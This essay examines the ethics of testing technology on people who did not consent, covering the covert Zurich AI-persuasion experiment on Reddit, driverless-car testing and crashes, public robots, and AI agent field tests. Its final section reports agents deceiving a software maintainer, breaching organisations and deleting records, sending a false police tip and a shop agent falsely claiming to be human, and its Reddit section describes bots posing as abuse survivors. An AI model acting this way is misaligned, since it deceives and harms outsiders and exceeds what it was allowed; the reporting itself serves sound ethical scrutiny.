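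The university told 404 Media that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects, so the committee could not stop them. The draft nonetheless says the committee approved the study, which readers would probably take to mean that the committee found it acceptable.

The researchers then changed the design. The moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. A committee can only weigh the risks of the study described to it, so this change should have prompted a new review.

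It is also unclear who was in charge. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university claims that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet the university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, asked for an apology and asked that the results not be published. They told the forum's members on 26 April. The university first replied that the project "yields important insights" and that suppressing it would be disproportionate. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, took the draft offline and apologised. The Atlantic's *The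 Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) quotes a message from one of the researchers saying that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them begin. That would help only if researchers follow the committee's advice, and the university did not announce that the advice would become binding. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company would keep strengthening its detection of fake accounts. The university promised an internal investigation, but no findings appear to be public.

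### Testing the researchers' defence

The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that AI persuasion is a serious risk that nobody had measured in the field, that disclosure would have ruined the measurement, and that the harm to each user was small.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The risk of covert AI persuasion is serious, but it only justifies an experiment that teaches people something they can't learn in a better way. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone there. This is a partial answer, because such a test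 can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers who ran the Reddit experiment also argued that malicious actors could already do the same thing. If so, the public needs a warning more than another demonstration.

The premise about disclosure treats several kinds of disclosure as one. Labelling each comment as AI-generated would certainly have changed the experiment, though perhaps not the result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Telling members that a study was under way might have made them suspicious of every comment, including the human ones. Asking the moderators in private would not have spoiled the experiment, but they say they would have refused. The obstacle was therefore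 their likely refusal, which a request for consent is meant to reveal.

Many of the comments were about subjects such as pit bulls or living with one's parents, and most people who read them probably lost a few minutes at worst. But a survivor of abuse who took comfort from another survivor's story could be badly hurt to learn that a model had made it up. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, rejects the idea that manipulating people by deception is low risk, and says the forum's reaction shows that the experiment did harm. The researchers counted deltas but did not measure distress, so neither they nor the university had much basis for saying the harm was small.

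### Harm to the forum itself

The moderators made a separate objection: "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." Counting only the harm to people who argued with a bot leaves out the effect on everyone else. Members of r/changemyview listen to strangers partly because they believe the strangers mean what they say. Now that they know some accounts were fake, they have reason to doubt a real survivor who tells her story, even if neither she nor they ever encountered a bot. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members can't trust that they are talking to people.

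This trust was arguably already misplaced, since Reddit has plenty of bots, and a forum that can't detect them is better off knowing. Members may well be more careful now. But with the moderators' help, the researchers could have exposed the weakness without any member having to confide in a fake survivor. For instance, they could have shown the moderators a batch of real and generated comments to see whether they could tell which were which.

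The harm also reaches people outside the forum. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), by members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, argues that the bots wronged the marginalised groups they impersonated. It also says that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict independent research while running their own experiments on users.

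Communities can object to much milder research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how researchers retracted their paper about a Reddit community after complaints that it had caused distress. The article also cites a 2021 review that found only 13.9% of Reddit studies mentioned ethics review. Ethics boards usually consider risks to individual participants, and many studies of public posts never reach a board, so a community's interests may go unrepresented unless someone asks its moderators.

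### When research ethics permits deception

Deception is common in psychology studies, and ethics boards often allow it. Participants usually know they are in a study but not exactly what it is about. Misinformation researchers, for example, may say a study is about news consumption in general, then explain its real purpose in a debriefing at the end. A good debriefing corrects any false beliefs the study created and lets people withdraw their data. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, two researchers in the field cited by Swissinfo, hold that people should still know from the start that they are taking part in research and explicitly agree to the use of their data.

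A waiver of consent goes further, because it lets researchers study people who don't know that they are in a study at all. The US federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, did not govern the Zurich experiment but are a useful yardstick. An ethics board may waive consent if:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the level people meet in daily life
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
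- they use identifiable private information only if the study needs it
- the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants learn the relevant facts afterwards, where appropriate.

The Zurich researchers could say that they did much the same as researchers who study discrimination, who have long worked without their subjects' consent. In discrimination studies, researchers send employers invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count who gets an interview. They don't ask for consent because employers who knew about the test would behave better. Each employer loses only the time it takes to read a CV.

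The experiment differs from fake-CV studies in its risks and its effect on members' rights. An employer who reads a fake CV makes a routine decision, whereas the bots tried to change what people believed, sometimes with invented stories of sexual violence. The forum's rules also gave members a specific reason to think they were talking to people. The profiling is hard to defend as necessary, because the researchers could have tested AI persuasion with the generic condition alone.

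Debriefing came late and reached people unevenly. The researchers offered to debrief the forum only after months of posting, and members heard nothing for another month while the moderators pursued their complaint. Authors who awarded a delta are easy to find and could have received a personal message, but people who only read a thread are harder to trace. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that nobody knows how many people the bots reached. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that taking part in research is a service, so people have to hear about the risks even when they are low. A debriefing can't meet that requirement because it comes after people have run the risk.

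### Did the secrecy produce valid knowledge?

Because the experiment was secret, the people who wrote the posts did not know they were being studied, so the conditions were realistic in that respect. The comparison with human commenters is much weaker. The researchers randomised which kind of AI reply a post received, but people chose which posts to answer, and many of their comments were probably careless. The researchers partly addressed this in their draft by ranking the personalised AI replies against individual members with a record of earning deltas. The AI replies did better than 98% of those members.

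The researchers also dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If the three conditions were equal in size, about 70 of the 478 earned a delta, a success rate of 14.6%. Even if none of the deleted posts would have earned one, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. So the accounts were probably unusually persuasive by the forum's standards.

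It is harder to say why the replies persuaded people, because the draft doesn't mention the invented identities or compare replies that used them with replies that didn't. A member who gave a delta to a supposed rape survivor may have been moved by the argument or by the belief that the writer had lived through it. If lying accounted for much of the persuasion, the experiment measured the effect of false testimony, which a person can also give, more than how well AI argues.

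Other hidden bots are a further problem. The Atlantic points out that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI. Suppose that 5% of the supposedly human comments came from AI accounts as persuasive as the generic condition. The true human rate, h, would then satisfy

0.027 = 0.05 × 0.168 + 0.95 × h

so h would be about 2.0%, and the draft would understate the AI's advantage. Bots among the authors of posts would do more damage, because a delta from a bot doesn't record a changed mind.

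The researchers also claim that no user raised concerns that AI had written their accounts' comments, and infer that such bots could blend into online communities. But a member of the team reviewed every comment, and the study plan, quoted in Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*, provided for action on any comment that revealed it was AI-generated, before or shortly after it appeared. People were therefore helping the bots avoid detection. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the team tried 34 accounts and that Reddit's systems shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their comments from other users. The other 13 survived, which suggests that a determined team can get past those systems.

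Even a sincere delta shows only that a poster reconsidered at the time. The researchers could have asked posters a few months later whether they still held the new view, but the researchers would have had to reveal who they were.

### Persuasion with the participants' agreement

Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion in people who had given informed consent. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human. The researchers hid only which of the two each person was talking to. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted about something non-political.

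Unlike the Reddit experiment, this study randomly assigned participants to talk to either a person or an AI. The AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary volunteers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and canvassers by 6.6 pence.

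The experiments also suggest why the AI won. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. These findings would worry anyone who runs a forum, and the researchers obtained them without having the AI pose as a survivor.

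Because participants had agreed to take part, the researchers could also contact them again in September 2026 to see whether the persuasion had lasted, which a count of deltas could not have shown. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

An earlier experiment with willing participants found that talking to a chatbot made some people doubt the conspiracy theories they believed in. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* has since flagged the paper over problems with its analysis, though the authors say a reanalysis gives much the same results. Readers can follow that correction because the study is public, but they can't do the same for the withdrawn Reddit results.

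Studies with consenting participants miss part of what happens on real forums. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, and people who would never sign up may react differently. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a political message and accepting it. A paid participant has more or less agreed to receive the message, while a forum user can scroll past it. Experiments with volunteers also can't show how long fake accounts survive or how those accounts affect a community over months.

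The Reddit experiment was not very representative either, because people post on r/changemyview to hear opposing arguments. Its results may not apply to someone who encounters a bot in the comments on a news story and doesn't want to reconsider their views.

Researchers could create more realistic conditions by setting up a forum whose members agree that some accounts may be AI for three months, without being told which. They could bar the bots from inventing trauma, compare replies that include other made-up experiences with replies that don't, and survey members about trust as well as persuasion. Members might be more suspicious than usual, but researchers could measure how much of that came from the warning by running a second forum with the same warning and no bots. To study bots that other people have already planted, researchers could work with existing forums and their data. The moderators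 of r/changemyview say they are happy to help researchers who ask first.

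## Self-driving cars and robots among people who did not agree to a test

Pedestrians can't avoid a driverless car being tested on a road they have to cross, whereas Reddit users could scroll past the Zurich bots. They may not know that the car is experimental, and its failure could kill them. Developers can't get consent from everyone who might use a street, so they have to limit the risk in other ways, mainly by testing in stages.

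### From simulation to an empty driver's seat

1. In **simulation**, the software drives a virtual car through virtual traffic. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, but the virtual pedestrians behave only as somebody's model predicts.
2. On a **closed track**, a real car meets staged hazards, such as a motorised dummy crossing the road. This tests the brakes and sensors, though only against hazards that somebody thought of.
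3. In **shadow mode**, a person drives while the software silently records what it would have done. Engineers can count how often it would have braked for nothing. Because it never acts, they don't learn how other drivers would have reacted.
4. With a **safety driver**, the software drives on public roads while an employee watches and takes over if necessary.
5. In **driverless operation**, nobody in the car can take over.

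Bystanders face a new risk from the fourth stage onwards. Evidence from that stage is also ambiguous, because a good safety driver prevents the crashes that would reveal the software's faults. California therefore makes companies report disengagements, which happen when the software hands over control or a person takes it. Koopman and Osyk (2019) criticised this measure because a company can improve its figures by letting the software carry on in riskier situations.

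### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

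| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected a "vehicle" outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified it as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified it as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
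| 1.2 | 43 | Saw a bicycle fully in its path and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Gave up control as the safety driver turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking across the road. It also didn't allow for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

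### False alarms and late braking

Uber's engineers worried that the software would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the wait began. After the wait, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. If hard braking could only reduce the speed of impact, the software sounded an alert and slowed gently instead.

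The worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a sudden stop on a 45 mph road can cause a rear-end collision. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions.

A simple model separates the engineers' objectives from the software's competence. Let p be the probability that a person is really in the way, H the harm that braking would prevent, and F the cost of a needless hard stop. Braking is the better choice when

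pH > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + H)

If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of hitting someone is above about 1%. Estimating that probability is a matter of competence, and Uber's software did it badly when it misclassified Herzberg. How much weight to give each outcome is a matter of objectives. Uber's rule made the car wait even when a collision was likely, and it gave almost no weight to reducing the injury once a crash was certain. The failure to account for jaywalking involved both competence and objectives, because the software predicted Herzberg's path badly after its designers had left out something that pedestrians often do.

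The cost of the wait can be estimated roughly. When it began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have given

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 64

so the car would have hit Herzberg at about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph, instead of 39. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate it takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so even without the wait the car would probably have hit her at more than 30 mph. After the crash Uber removed the wait, quadrupled the limit on build-up, and let the car brake hard to soften a crash it could not avoid.

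The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber could have run the same track test before putting the car on the road.

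### The safety driver who stopped watching

Uber's design depended on the safety driver to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

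The driver's inattention was also predictable. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as the machine improves. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage from the cameras that filmed drivers, even though they had already caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy.

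A human backup adds much less protection than it seems to when nobody checks on it. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. Together they would miss one in 100,000, if their failures were independent. If the driver is looking at a phone 34% of the time and misses everything then, the combined rate is

0.001 × (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00035

or about one in 2,900, which is 35 times as high. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two employees in each car, installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and drove no faster than 25 mph.

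### Why 275 million miles?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans at the time suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, with miles in place of people, ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes this many miles without a death:

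3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need more than 12 years to drive the required distance. If one death occurred along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much more driving, an estimated 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 43.6. The difference of 10.9 is 1.65 times the random variation expected in the smaller number (√43.6 ≈ 6.6), just enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test.

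*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact probability of seeing no deaths. It applies only weakly to the 5 billion figure, since 44 deaths is not a very small number.

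Developers also keep changing the software, so miles driven by last year's version are evidence about this year's only if the changes made it no worse. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. The additions they suggest include simulators, staged scenarios and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication.

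The public therefore has to share the road with these cars before anyone can know their death rate. Supporters of testing can argue that delaying a safer car also leads to deaths, since human drivers killed more than 32,000 Americans in 2013 alone. That argument is good for a car that is probably already safer than a human driver, but poor for Uber's car in 2018, whose emergency braking was in some respects worse than the Volvo system it replaced. The people who benefit from better software later also may not be the people crossing the road now. At the least, a test should not put bystanders at more risk than an ordinary car with an ordinary driver does.

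### Counting injuries before there are enough deaths

Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers sooner by counting less serious crashes, which are more common. In 2013 the United States had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. By the same formula, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show parity with human drivers.

Injuries are only a proxy for deaths, though. Human drivers cause about 70 injuries for every death, and a driverless car could have a different ratio. For example, it might almost never bump into the car in front but occasionally fail to see a person lying in the road. It would then have an excellent injury rate but a death rate no better than a human driver's.

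Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the largest comparisons of this type. In 2025 *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of human drivers' crashes in the same areas.

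| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death, all crashes | 85% (95% interval 39% to 99%) |
| Any injury, with another vehicle at an intersection | 96% |
| Any injury, with a pedestrian | 92% |
| Any injury, with a cyclist | 82% |
| Any injury, with a motorcyclist | 82% |

These are large differences, and the figure for pedestrians matters most to people who never chose to ride in a Waymo. But the interval for serious injuries is wide because there were so few. The study also covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths over the study's 56.7 million miles, and would have a 54% chance of causing none. Waymo's cars have driven much further since then. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University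 and a frequent critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued that good results on minor crashes don't establish that a car will kill fewer people.

The choice of benchmark is also disputable. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never report theirs to the police, so the researchers adjusted the human figures upwards. A larger adjustment makes Waymo look better. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. That average is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mix of driving, but it is too lenient for judging whether the car drives as well as a sober professional, which is what a passenger expects of a taxi.

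A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this problem. It covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for newer cars as well as for all cars. Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars, but that figure is based on only two injury claims against Waymo. Neither study was independent of Waymo. Outside researchers could test the results by choosing the benchmark themselves before they see Waymo's crash records.

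### Near misses, recalls and missing footage

Crash rates don't include dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The Austin school district had recorded repeated violations with cameras on its buses, including some after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. The cars hadn't hit any children, so these failures would not have shown up in Waymo's injury figures. Waymo had also recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 because they were at risk of hitting gates and chains.

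In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Federal investigators examined whether the car should already have been going more slowly because children were arriving at school. The car may have reacted faster than a person could and still have given too little weight to the chance that a child was hidden from view. That would be closer to a fault in its objectives than in its reaction time.

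Judgements like this depend on evidence the company holds. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because Uber gave them its data. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was less open in October 2023, after a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

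California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise did not at first show it the footage of a taxi dragging a woman, and suspended the company's driverless permits. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator and later admitted that the report was false. The missing seconds showed that the software had failed to detect the woman under the car, while the rest of the video showed only that she was thrown in front of a taxi that could hardly have avoided her. A company could prevent this problem by automatically sending regulators the raw recordings of every injury crash.

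### Robots in a church and a bistro

Most robots in public places are slower and lighter than cars, so researchers worry less about deaths and more about cables, blocked exits and unwanted recording. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) drew on their own experience and interviews with six other researchers to write *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*. The checklist sorts 48 topics by phase (before, during or after the study) and by whether they concern the robot, the people or the public site. For example, it advises researchers to visit the site at the time of day they plan to use it, keep emergency exits clear, and give passers-by a way to request deletion of their data.

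The checklist hasn't been shown to reduce accidents. One of its creators used it in a university building and found it helpful for getting permission and for writing instructions that assistants could follow. Even so, more people turned up than expected, the robot had to move more, and one of its motors overheated.

Visitors also do things that no consent procedure anticipates. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a talking robot head that was placed in a large British church for three days to survey visitors and answer questions about the building's history. Some visitors stared at the robot without replying, or held up a phone that hid their face from its camera. Others tapped its microphone as if it were a button. Children and adults touched its face, and one person tried to roll its head, which could have damaged the motors.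 Tourists stepped into the cordoned-off area, where the power cables were, to take photographs. When the robot ended a conversation that had gone off topic, one member of the group called it "a whore".

The researchers replaced written consent forms with a large sign that explained the study and what data the robot collected. Some people read the sign and left without speaking to the robot, which may mean the sign worked. But they had to stand in front of the robot to read it, which put off others who might have wanted a turn. Blair and colleagues think the wording was too technical. A sign also informs people without getting their agreement, and anyone reading it is already within range of the sensors. It would be better placed at the church entrance, with a simple map showing where the robot can see and hear.

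For ethical reasons the researchers did not film visitors, so their findings rest on the notes of one observer who walked around the church. That protected people who had come to pray, but nobody else can check what happened or how often. One visitor who happily used ChatGPT in private did not want to be seen using AI in public. Another feared that the robot would disturb the quiet. Both had a stake in how the robot was used, but their wishes would not appear in a record of its conversations.

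Getting people to use a robot can be harder than getting their consent. *Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers installed a robot barista called Basil in the bistro of an English housing complex for people over 50. Residents who signed a consent form could have one free coffee a day. The researchers wanted to know whether people would return more often if the robot told stories than if it gave plain facts. In five weeks Basil served 44 coffees to 32 people. Only eight came more than once, far too few to compare the two styles.

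The low numbers reflect both what residents thought of having a robot and how often the machine didn't work. One resident said she would rather have a human to talk to. But Basil also had trouble hearing people at lunchtime, the text on its tablet was too small, and the coffee machine broke down in the second week. One resident never got a coffee. Only five residents gave exit interviews, so the researchers know least about those who tried the robot once and left.

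Basil was supposed to give staff more time to talk to residents, but staff spent time helping residents use it. Lunch in the bistro was some residents' only company, so a more reliable Basil might have done them more harm by replacing their conversations with people. Wilson and colleagues recognise this danger and plan to study it more deliberately. They could compare how long residents talk to staff and to each other on days with and without the robot. This would also let residents who dislike the robot eat lunch without it a few days a week.

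## AI agents tested in a working shop and on the live internet

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a messaging service, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent with internet access can affect people anywhere. Developers have tested agents on willing colleagues and, unintentionally, on strangers.

### Claude runs an office shop

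In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model's instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the company's messaging system. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and, without the model's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler. The model's email tool couldn't send real emails.

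Anthropic tracked the shop's net value, which fell over the month. The sharpest drop came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and the model bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. When a customer pointed out that its 25% employee discount applied to about 99% of its customers, it announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

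In the strangest episode, which lasted from 31 March to 1 April, the model claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

Pricing the cubes without checking their cost was incompetence. The discounts look more like misalignment, because Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. Customers might have rated the shop highly in a survey, because they were getting bargains at the owner's expense. The model did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

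### Newer models, better tools and an AI boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up, covers a second phase with newer models and additional shops in New York and London. The model could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare.

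Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive granted nearly 90% of requests to be lenient with customers and refused more than 100. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, so Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of it.

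People still had to step in. The agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In both cases another employee pointed out the problem.

### What one shop can show

A shop like this is a useful field test because it exposes an agent to real people for months with little risk of serious harm. The customers knew that an AI ran it, and they could get some of the same drinks free from the office fridge. They had their own reasons to bargain and thought of tricks that the designers of a simulation might not have. However, they were not typical shoppers, because many tried to make the model misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test it, and they also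 found ways to get free goods.

One month in one shop is too little data for a good estimate of how often something happens. The agent had an identity crisis in the only month observed, which is consistent with a monthly chance of anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence.

The improvement in the second phase is just as hard to explain. Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the staff, often at overlapping times. The customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. With shops in three cities, Anthropic could have introduced each new tool in one shop at a time, in random order. That would have helped separate the tool's effect from that of customer fatigue, although three shops are too few to detect a small difference.

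### Tests that reached strangers

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

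The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, or 21%. This rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would happen again, because the runs weren't independent (some agents reused material that an earlier one had left online) and an error in some of the prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Unlike AISI, which had chosen to connect its test to the internet, Anthropic thought its tests were offline.

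Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also accepts that it relied too heavily on what the models had said they believed.

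In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. But in the reruns, when the researchers restarted that model many times from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the attempts. As with the identity crisis in the shop, a single run was a poor guide to how a model usually behaves.

### Who paid, and when they found out

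| Who was affected | When it happened | When the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainer and other GitHub users (AISI) | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | 23–24 July |
| A further target (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September |

AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report on 4 August, and worked with GitHub to tell the users involved. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published three days later. By September it had notified everyone affected. The delays were mainly in detecting the incidents. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, and that search missed the case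 from January.

The Philadelphia case in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* shows that a test can reach outsiders without hacking. While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, a small Claude model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it, but the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had got through, it could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

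AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which is accurate if harm means damage to computers or data. But someone who had not agreed to take part still had to deal with an agent's attempts at deception. The harm was clearer in the Anthropic incident that affected data most severely, in which a model copied users' records in bulk from a company's database and deleted some. Those users were connected to the test only through the company. In July Anthropic described notifying the companies but did not mention notifying the people whose records were in the data.

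Redress was limited. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and Anthropic offered the organisations help repairing the damage. Neither of their first reports mentions compensation or an outside body that could hear complaints. Testers could set money aside for compensation in advance, as sponsors of clinical trials often do.

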